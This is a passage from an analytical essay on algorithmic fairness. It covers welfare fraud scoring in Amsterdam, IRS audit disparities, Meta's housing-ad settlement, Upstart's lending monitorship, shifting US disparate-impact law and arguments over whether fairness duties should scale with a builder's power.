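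The council didn't want the city to score applicants at all, so no choice of fairness measure could have answered this objection. Benefit recipients elsewhere may feel the same way. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected to the target and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A planner would probably ask this too, since an eligible person who gets nothing may lose more than the city loses from a mistaken payment. But finding such people would conflict with the purpose of Smart Check, which was supposed to save the city money, because it would increase the city's costs.

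The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Cowgill and Tucker warn that companies may return decisions to people if they fear criticism of an algorithm, and this warning seems to apply to public bodies as well.

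### Scarcity and the size of a gap

A public body may also create gaps between groups when it decides whom to serve first. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of sharing out a scarce resource. An agency can serve everyone in the highest-priority category before moving to the next, or it can reserve a fixed share of places for each category.

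They illustrate this with the shelter population of a large North American city, and suppose that the city gives permanent housing to families before single adults. Refugees are more likely than other shelter residents to be in families. If the city can house only 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees get housing, compared with 4.4% of others. A planner might consider a gap of 1.1 percentage points acceptable, but a refugee's chance of getting housing is 26% higher than another resident's. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would cut this advantage to 13%.

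The city in this example ignores refugee status and makes no prediction errors, so the gap comes entirely from its priorities and its budget. The gap would disappear if there were enough housing for everyone. Reserving places for single adults narrows it, but would make some families wait longer, even though the city put them first because it considered them more vulnerable. Moon and Guha suggest that people waiting for housing may notice relative chances more than differences in percentage points, but they did not ask any of these people.

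The difference between the two measures also matters for tax audits. If the IRS halved its audits of every kind of EITC claimant, the gap in audit rates between Black claimants and others would shrink from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. The agency could therefore report a much smaller gap without changing how it chooses whom to audit.

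### When a budget works like profit

A public body on a tight budget can count its own costs and overlook the burden on other people, as a company seeking profit can. The IRS saves money by auditing people by mail, but the taxpayer has to find the documents and wait for the refund. Philadelphia's probation department similarly adjusted its forecasts to the number of people it could supervise. A company that predicts medical costs leaves out illness that nobody has paid to treat.

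The two pressures differ, however. A company that could find $4,200 by spending another $310 would have a strong reason to spend it, but the IRS depends on Congress for its budget and may have to pass up audits that would more than pay for themselves. In this case, an organisation that maximised net revenue might choose the broader target, which would reverse the racial gap among EITC claimants.

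Politics can also narrow a public body's target. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement and congressional Republicans agreed to keep funding the credit. In Amsterdam, politics had the opposite effect, because an elected official had to defend the model to the city council. But public accountability does not guarantee that anyone will check for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

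### What an audit cannot reveal about intention

These audits can show how a target affects different groups, but not why the builder chose it. A company that predicts medical costs would produce the same scores whether it chose that target because the data were easy to get, because its customers wanted to save money, or because nobody had thought about unequal access to care.

Computers choose most EITC audits without using race, so different treatment of identical returns because of the taxpayer's race is very unlikely to explain most of the racial gap in audits that Elzayn and colleagues found. But this is little evidence of why officials chose the target. They could have chosen overclaimed credits in order to audit more Black taxpayers, or because they wanted cheap audits and weren't thinking about race. The researchers also had to simulate the selection system because its details are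 confidential. Their simulation produced a racial gap similar to the real one, which suggests that the choice of target matters but doesn't show why officials made it.

Records written before a system's results are known are better evidence of intention. Amsterdam listed avoiding bias as an aim in internal documents while it was still developing its model, then spent time and money trying to achieve it. A builder's response to an audit is also informative. Since 2023 the IRS has known that its focus on overclaimed credits contributes to the racial gap. Keeping that focus would not prove that the IRS wants the gap, but the agency could no longer say it was unaware of the effect.

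## What law and settlements require of companies and public bodies

A court may have to decide whether a builder meant to treat groups differently, which an audit rarely reveals. How much intent matters and what the builder must check in advance depend on the country, the kind of decision, and whether the builder is a company or a public body.

### Different duties for different builders

In the United States, the constitutional right to equal protection binds governments but not private companies, and it mainly restricts intentional discrimination. A public body needs a compelling reason to use race in a decision and a strong reason to use sex. The Supreme Court held in Washington v. Davis (1976) that an unequal result alone does not prove a violation. The person suing must show that officials chose the policy at least partly because it would harm the affected group. The racial gap in tax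 audits would therefore be hard to challenge on these grounds without evidence of why the IRS chose its target.

Companies must follow laws against discrimination in employment, housing and credit, some of which also cover unintended harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which a power company required diplomas and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, although employees who had never met them did the same jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it intended to discriminate.

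A disparate-impact case usually follows a burden-shifting test, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote into its rules in 2013, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The person suing must first show that a practice has an unequal effect. The company must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. If it can, the person suing may still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same purpose with a less unequal effect.

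The test doesn't require any of the four fairness measures. It usually starts by comparing selection rates, but a company can justify a gap by showing that its algorithm accurately predicts something the business needs. US employment regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. The profit-seeking lender in the earlier loan example has a ratio of only 0.4. To reach four-fifths, it would have to lend to 20 more people in group B, which would cut its profit from 350 to 250. Those borrowers would gain slightly more than the lender lost, but a court would be unlikely to accept that a model that gives up 29% of profit serves the same business purpose. The law may therefore make a company look for cheap ways to narrow a gap, but it doesn't make the company choose as a social planner would.

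The statutes also cover many public bodies, so the law does not divide companies neatly from social planners. In a 2015 case against a Texas state agency, for example, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. US law also restricts the separate thresholds that a planner might set for each group. Since 1991, for instance, it has barred employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes.

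Before they act, British public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Companies have this duty only when they carry out public functions. Both companies and public authorities must avoid indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, unless they can justify it.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to face recognition in Bridges v South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had sued the police for scanning crowds in Cardiff with a company's software. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it ruled against the police partly because they had never checked it for bias by race or sex. The supplier kept details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable, but held that the police could not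 meet their own duty by relying on a supplier that would not share this information.

An American court deciding an equal protection claim would instead have asked whether the police meant to discriminate. The British duty is more demanding because it requires a public body to look for bias, but it sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. A police force that measured a gap in error rates, considered it seriously and went ahead anyway might well comply with the duty.

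The EU's AI Act also requires some organisations to assess how certain high-risk systems may affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. This duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank and a benefits office therefore both have to make the assessment, while a private employer screening applicants for its own jobs generally does not. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed it to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports this change and a longer delay, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

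### Rules that don't choose a measure

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) criticise the AI Act for requiring accuracy, privacy and protection against bias without ranking them or setting minimum levels. They find the same problem in most government frameworks. They imagine a court choosing among three tools for pretrial decisions. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates but makes slightly more mistakes about everyone. The third is accurate and neutral but needs much more sensitive personal data. None of the frameworks they examined would settle which tool the court should choose.

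Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators avoid choosing what counts as fair and then criticise whatever the builder chose. Their main example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Its first case of algorithmic discrimination was a lender that charged graduates of a historically Black university more to refinance a student loan. The underlying study had compared three invented applicants who differed only in having attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask two questions that the Blueprint does not answer: were the lender's predictions wrong more often for Black borrowers, and how much accuracy should the lender give up to charge everyone the same?

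They propose that where the law sets no priority, regulators should accept an algorithm as "fair enough" if its builder made the trade-offs deliberately and carefully. This would protect builders from criticism they could not have predicted. But it would also leave the choice to the builder, and a lender can think carefully about its borrowers' interests and still decide not to give up any profit for them. It would be better for regulators to state in advance which gap they care about and how large it may be. The US Justice Department did this in its settlement with Meta, which shows that it is possible but hard to do well.

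### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook, now Meta, of housing discrimination. It objected to the options Facebook gave advertisers for choosing an audience and to how Facebook's algorithm delivered the ads. An advertiser may ask to reach everyone in a city, but the algorithm selects which of those people see the ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. If it predicts more clicks from white users, it may show them an apartment ad more often, even though the advertiser didn't ask for this.

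The Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022 and settled it at once. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Let e_g be group g's share of all the ads that this audience saw in those 30 days, and d_g its share of the views of one particular housing ad. The variance is

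½ × Σ |e_g − d_g|

where the sum runs over the groups. If women have 60% of the eligible audience's views but 75% of the housing ad's, the variance is 15%, because 15% of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to make the shares match.

Of the four fairness measures, this is closest to equal selection rates, since it doesn't depend on who wants to move or can afford the home. But it gives more weight to people who use Meta's platforms heavily. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many ads, the system is designed to give women two-thirds of the housing ad's views.

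In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out numerical targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, and the results that a reviewer later confirmed in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Each figure is the share of housing ads that stayed within the stated variance.

| | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
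|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but the targets still allow much inequality. About one in seven of these ads had a racial variance above 10%.

The independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures. It could not see data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on synthetic data. This access was far less than the full disclosure that Rambachan and colleagues' model assumes. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues,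 2025) adds that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

### What the settlement did not measure

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In the 18 pairs used to study race, the variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%.

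The system did what the settlement required, but on average each ad reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. This is the kind of harm that Hu and Chen warned about, where a rule narrows a gap without helping anyone. The settlement allows it because the targets do not require Meta to maintain the total audience.

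The loss of reach was avoidable, because Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same total budget. They ran separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, each with a quarter of the money. Most advertisers do not know users' race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them, using estimates like those it already makes from surnames and postal areas. The test ads cost only $20 each and ran for a day, so the results for large campaigns could be different.

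The settlement also counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly equal. It gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues estimated from data on political ads that Meta could exempt about 79% of all views from the 10% limit by exempting the largest 19% of ads, which the final target for race would allow. They did not find that Meta does this, but the compliance reports would not reveal it.

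Meta also applied the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require, allowing a rare comparison between what one company does under a legal obligation and what it does voluntarily. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users, close to the 42% they estimated as the system's target. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not much below the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one ad and three audiences, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Meta seems to have set a much looser standard for job and credit ads, where nobody could enforce a stricter one.

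The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly what happened to the system afterwards. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Meta's help page for advertisers on housing, job and finance ads hardly changed between 28 June and 1 August, but that page doesn't cover the delivery system. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but once the agreement expired, the company no longer had to meet the targets or report on them.

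### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

The lender in the Blueprint's example was Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. After the study appeared, Upstart made an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, and let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor would test whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

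In its second report, in 2021, the monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Upstart approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. It compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, and explained that the gap was not by itself a violation but did oblige Upstart to look for alternatives. It found no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model was a close proxy for race, so there was no obvious variable to remove. Upstart blamed the gap on "decades of racial inequities" affecting the whole industry, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

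In 2022 the monitor, Relman Colfax, identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have narrowed the gap, but Upstart had already updated its own model. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current and future models rather than adopt that alternative. A lender that updates its models often can, even unintentionally, make a finding out of date before anyone acts on it.

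Upstart and the monitor still disagreed about how accurate an alternative had to be when the monitor issued its final report in March 2024. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but argued that the proposed alternative would make its model unacceptably less accurate. It offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*.

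Relman Colfax, the monitor, argued that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform on future loans, so a comparison of two models should allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a lender tests its current model and a fairer one on separate samples of 10,000 loans each. Borrowers default on 5.0% of the loans under the current model and 5.2% under the fairer one. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.6 percentage points between samples of this size, so the lender can't be confident that the fairer model is worse. The monitor would presumably treat the two as comparable. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor criticising the assumption that an alternative must perform exactly as well as the original.

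The monitor has the better argument against requiring a fairer model to perform exactly as well as the original, because almost any alternative will score slightly worse on some test, if only by chance. But uncertainty can't determine how much accuracy a lender should give up. The lender's best guess is still that the fairer model will produce 200 more defaults in every 100,000 loans. If the lender tested each model on a million loans, the margin for chance would shrink to about 0.06 percentage points, and the same difference would count as a real loss. A lender with more data would then have to give up less for fairness, which makes little sense. To avoid this, a regulator would have to state how much real loss is acceptable. Some of the lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed set their own limits of 1% or 2%.

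Meta and Upstart both accepted a measure that compares how much each group gets, although it suits neither company's commercial interests. A court judgment let the Justice Department hold Meta to numerical targets, which Meta met while passing much of the cost on to advertisers. Upstart's monitor could only make recommendations, so the company decided how much accuracy to give up.

### How the federal government changed its mind

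In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) reports the order's position that equal treatment under the law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". His administration's principles for chatbots also treat some efforts to promote diversity as a form of bias.

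The mathematics of fairness does not determine whether companies should be liable for unequal results. A serious argument against liability is that a company that fears a lawsuit may start to manage its results by race. Meta's system keeps individual users' race out of its bidding decisions, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the system works as intended, the effect is the same as if it had used such data directly. The argument for liability is that an algorithm that treats people equally can still continue past discrimination when its data reflect it, and that intention is very hard to prove when a computer makes the decision.

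Agencies have since carried out much of the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, including many city governments, police forces and public hospitals, so this change reduces the duties of public bodies in particular.

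The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed with a rule on credit that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the bureau reasoned that a law against discrimination "on the basis of" race does not cover unintended effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may disagree.

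The credit rule also limits special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that have had little access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders. If so, besides no longer requiring companies to narrow gaps, the government has made it harder for lenders to choose to give a disadvantaged group extra weight, as some planners would.

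HUD adopted its disparate-impact rule for housing in 2013, under President Obama. During Trump's first term it revised the rule to make claims harder to prove, and under President Biden it restored the earlier version. In January 2026 it proposed to abolish the rule and leave the question to the courts. This was still a proposal in April (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*), and HUD does not appear to have made it final since. If it does, people can still sue under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, which an agency can't overrule.

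A public body's idea of fairness can change at the next election, whereas a social planner's depends on a welfare function that stays the same unless the economist changes it. In 2022 the Justice Department made Meta equalise the delivery of housing ads, but in 2026 it joined a lawsuit against a state law on algorithmic discrimination. Such changes don't always follow party lines, since HUD filed its complaint against Facebook during Trump's first term.

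### The states

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, the Justice Department joined, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

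Colorado's new law focuses on telling people when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. It drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, and can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but LawFuel reports that the suspension of enforcement also covers the new law and will last until after the court rules on a further request from xAI.

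Other states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of AI in lending. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department removed its own. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it.

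A lender operating nationwide may therefore face no federal examination for disparate impact, while a state attorney general can still sue it over the same model. A lender that reviews its models purely because of legal risk, like one in Black and colleagues' interviews, may now test them only for the states that still enforce the doctrine. If some lenders keep testing everywhere despite the weaker federal rules, that would be some of the best evidence yet that a company can care about unequal results for reasons other than the law.

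## Whether the fairness standard should depend on who builds the algorithm

If a lender tests its models only where a state attorney general might sue, the practical question is whether builders will obey a standard that doesn't fit their incentives. There is also a moral question of whether builders with more power over people owe them more. Regulators may need to inspect a lender that would lose money by meeting an equal opportunity standard, but the lender's reluctance doesn't show that it owes applicants less. A benefits office might willingly meet a strict standard, but the reason for the standard would still be that claimants have nowhere else to go.

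In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that organisations bound to maximise profit are "structurally incapable" of choosing technology that broadly improves welfare, so outsiders have to change what is profitable. He also argues that self-determination is a goal in itself, which would give people a claim to a say over algorithms even if companies chose well.

The question applies to what an algorithm is built to predict as well as to how its fairness is measured. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) notes that a company and society may have very different incentives to close the gap between what an algorithm predicts and what matters.

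### One standard for every builder

A creditworthy person who is denied a loan goes without the same amount of money whether a bank or a public agency made the mistake. This is the simplest argument for holding every builder to one standard. A common standard also prevents evasion, because if cities had to meet strict rules for their own software but companies did not, a city could avoid the rules by buying from a vendor.

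The weakness of this position is that the harm depends on what else is available. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of creditworthy applicants are refused by all three. If all three buy the same score from one vendor and use the same threshold, the figure is 20%, as it would be with a single public lender. Each lender has the same false negative rate in both cases, but creditworthy applicants are 25 times as likely to go without a loan when the lenders share a score.

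Supporters of a single standard could reply that the standard should limit people's chance of going without a loan, rather than each lender's error rate. The same principle would then apply to every lender, but it would be stricter for a monopoly than for a lender with many rivals.

### More latitude for companies

Autor (2026), an economist reviewing Kasy's 2025 book, raises an obvious objection to special rules for AI. Companies also use data, expertise and energy to make products such as breakfast cereal, which need no political theory because consumers who dislike them don't have to buy them. Autor thinks Kasy has a good answer, but the objection is strong where people have real alternatives.

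Another argument is that a bank's managers look after the owners' money and may not be entitled to spend it on their own idea of equality. The stronger libertarian view, which Kasy describes but rejects, is that any outcome is just if it results from private property, contracts and voluntary exchange, whatever its effect on people's welfare. On that view, a refused applicant has no complaint because nobody owed them a loan.

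The best case for a looser standard is probably a small lender that would otherwise leave the market. Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example has fixed costs of 250. With no fairness standard, it earns 350 before fixed costs and stays open. Meeting equal opportunity as cheaply as possible cuts those earnings to 208, so it closes, and its 70 borrowers lose loans worth 840 to them unless another lender takes them on. Under the same standard, a lender with ten times as many customers and fixed costs of 1,000 would earn 2,080 and stay open. Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, notes that standards requiring expertise and investment keep smaller firms out, so large companies may have a financial reason to welcome them.

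But a government can help the small lender afford the standard without deciding that the lender's applicants deserve less. It could, for instance, provide free testing tools or subsidise the loans it wants made. In the loan example, a payment of just over 5 for each loan to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would make all 130 loans worthwhile for the lender. This would cost the public about 650 and benefit the borrowers by 780. The company would make the same loans as the planner while still maximising profit. The calculation leaves out the cost of raising taxes, which could easily use up the difference.

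Competition also protects some people much better than others. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool is not the employer's customer, so has no purchase to withhold. People can also be harmed by data that others supply. Kasy imagines a health insurer that pays volunteers for their medical records and keeps each record private. The insurer uses the records to learn which publicly known characteristics predict a disease, then charges more to everyone with those characteristics, including people who refused to volunteer.

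The case for latitude mostly disappears when the platform is a monopoly. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) calls social networks and gig-work platforms "artificial natural monopolies". Users stay where everyone else is only because the platforms prevent them from connecting with people on rival services. Phone companies connect calls to each other's customers, so people can switch companies and still reach everyone. If a regulator made platforms do the same, users could leave more easily, and the case for latitude would regain some of its strength.

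### Stricter duties as power grows

A third position is that the standard should depend on how much power the builder has over the people it judges, regardless of whether the builder is public or private. That power depends on how much is at stake, whether people can go elsewhere, and how many decisions follow the same rule. A benefits office has great power over claimants because it has no rivals, and a dominant job platform may have nearly as much over job seekers.

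Slee explains why private companies can end up with this kind of power without seeking it. Once people care about a score, they change their behaviour to improve it, which makes the score less accurate. To protect its accuracy, the company makes rules about acceptable behaviour and checks whether people follow them. The company thus ends up governing the people it set out to rank, and Slee warns that its controls may be arbitrary and restrictive.

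This position deals well with a vendor that sells to government. The vendor may be small and have many competitors, but a defendant can't choose a court that uses a different risk score. The strict duty should therefore apply to the decision, whoever wrote the software. Whoever chose the target or set the threshold should answer for that choice. Northpointe, for example, would answer for the design of COMPAS, and Broward County for using its general score on women instead of the separate test. Unless the contract makes these responsibilities clear, the vendor and the agency can each blame the other.

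However, a company's power is hard to measure. A lender with 5% of the market seems to have little power, but if most of its rivals use the same vendor's score as it does, its applicants have fewer real alternatives than its market share suggests. A regulator would have to consider how many lenders share a score as well as how many compete.

A more serious problem is that we can judge from a builder's power how strict its duty should be, but not what the duty should require. A dominant hospital company that predicts medical costs could meet a very strict rule on equal error rates and still overlook sick patients.

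### The case against fairness constraints

Kasy and Abebe would address this problem by asking who chooses the algorithm's objective. They argue that fairness measures based on merit, such as predictive parity and equal error rates, have three limits.

Under the measures, inequality is acceptable if merit explains it, and merit means whatever serves the decision-maker. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist concludes that the system isn't discriminatory, since it maximises profit as intended. In Kasy's other example, a university admits students from underrepresented groups with lower predicted grades, and an auditor calls this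 biased.

These examples count against merit-based measures but not against every existing standard. Equal selection rates don't depend on merit, and a US court might ask the company to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Kasy also argues that the conflicts between fairness measures disappear when profits are maximised, but this can be true only if the company predicts perfectly or almost perfectly. The lender in the loan example earned as much as its information allowed and still failed equal opportunity.

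Kasy and Abebe next object that the measures cover only what happens within the algorithm and leave out inequality outside it. They illustrate this with a government that subsidises an employer for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. Productive and unproductive members of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups each make up a quarter of the population. Members of the advantaged group start with a welfare of 1 and members of the disadvantaged group with 0, and a job adds 1. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people. With it, the employer also hires the unproductive members of the disadvantaged group.

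| | With the subsidy | Without the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of disadvantaged people, productive and unproductive | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Welfare of advantaged people, productive and unproductive | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Productive share of hires, disadvantaged and advantaged | 50% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

Ending the subsidy achieves predictive parity, but the only people whose welfare changes are some of the worst off, who lose their jobs. The example leaves out what the subsidy costs taxpayers. A planner who included that cost might prefer to give the money directly to the disadvantaged group.

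Finally, the measures compare groups and can hide inequality within them. In another example, the first group has equal numbers of people worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to an employer, and the second has equal numbers worth 1 and 2. The wage is 0.7, so the employer hires everyone worth at least 1. The average hire is worth 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which violates predictive parity. The employer can comply by no longer hiring people worth 1 from the second group. They were already the worse-off half of that group, and nobody in the first group gains a job.

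In Kasy and Abebe's test on COMPAS scores, perfect prediction widened the spread in jail time and raised the estimated average from 44 days to 57, although the share of people flagged hardly changed. The average probably rose partly because the researchers gave everyone who reoffended the maximum score of 10.

Kasy and Abebe recommend that auditors estimate how an algorithm changes people's lives. An auditor would choose the outcomes that matter to people, such as income or time in jail, decide whose outcomes to count, and estimate the effect of switching from one algorithm to another. This is much harder than comparing error rates because it requires evidence of cause and effect. It also requires value judgments, which Kasy and Abebe want auditors to make openly at the start.

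### Whose interests a rule serves

To study power, Kasy and Abebe reverse the planner's problem. A planner starts with welfare weights and works out whom to select. They start with the selections and work out what weights would make them optimal. Suppose selecting a person costs c and improves that person's outcome by Δ on average. If ω is the weight on that person's gain, then:

- selecting the person is optimal only if ω ≥ c/Δ
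- rejecting the person is optimal only if ω ≤ c/Δ

For example, suppose an employment service offers a training course that costs 2,000 per person. The course would raise Anna's earnings by 3,000 and Ben's by 6,000. If the service accepts Anna and rejects Ben, Anna's weight must be at least 2,000/3,000, or 0.67, and Ben's at most 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. The service is acting as if a gain to Anna mattered at least twice as much as the same gain to Ben. If it accepts Ben and rejects Anna, we learn only that Anna's weight is at most twice Ben's. The service might value them equally or favour Anna slightly.

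In the loan example, an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would gain 6 on average from a loan that would cost the lender 5. By refusing, the lender acts as if each unit of the applicant's gain were worth at most 5/6 of a unit of its own profit. Its loans to stronger applicants don't show how much it values their gains, because it would make those loans even if it didn't care about borrowers at all.

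Kasy and Abebe treat these weights as one measure of people's social power. That seems too strong for a lender, whose best customers may be profitable without having any influence over it. The weights are more convincing as a measure of whose interests a rule serves, which can differ from whose interests its designers meant it to serve or whose it appears to serve.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied a similar method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families who sent their children to school or took them to the doctor. The government had introduced the programme in randomly chosen villages first, so the researchers could estimate how much different families gained from it.

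The programme's poverty score gave indigenous households 47% higher priority than similar non-indigenous households. But because indigenous households gained so much more from the payments, the ranking was consistent with giving their welfare 11.7% less weight than that of others. A planner who weighted all households equally would have given indigenous households far higher priority than the government did.

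This doesn't show that officials cared less about indigenous families, because they designed the score to find poor households, not those that would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues note that officials may also have been wrong about the gains, or have relied on characteristics that the analysis left out. The method assumes that any outcome it omits has no value, and some of its results are very imprecise. For example, its best estimate for child health implausibly implies that the programme placed a slight positive value on sick days.

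A regulator could use this method on companies, but it would need to know how much rejected people would have gained. Measuring that usually takes an experiment that gives some people the loan, job or advertisement at random. Digital companies are well placed to run such experiments, but outsiders would need access to the results.

### Public control of the objective

If an algorithm serves its owner's objective, the most direct remedy is to let other people choose the objective. Kasy (2025), in *The Means of Prediction*, argues that control over AI depends on control over data, computing power, expertise and energy. He wants the people an algorithm affects to have a say in what it maximises. One method is sortition, in which randomly selected people meet to study an issue and decide, as a jury does. Another is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on each issue or delegate their vote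 to someone they trust.

Kasy thinks ordinary people can choose an algorithm's objective because they need to understand only what it maximises, not how. As Autor puts it, people can vote on who has the right of way in crosswalks without being automotive engineers. Deciding who should take part is harder. If only the applicants in the loan example chose the lender's objective, they might well choose to lend to everyone. They would gain 1,620, but the lender would lose 300 and eventually close. Any decision about who controls the objective therefore has to include who pays for the losses.

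Public control is also easier to arrange for some builders than for others. An agency that buys an algorithm from a vendor can hold a hearing on the algorithm's target and write the result into the contract. A monopoly platform could be required to let a randomly chosen panel of users decide what its feed should promote. A small lender could hardly run its own panel, though one panel might set rules for the whole market.

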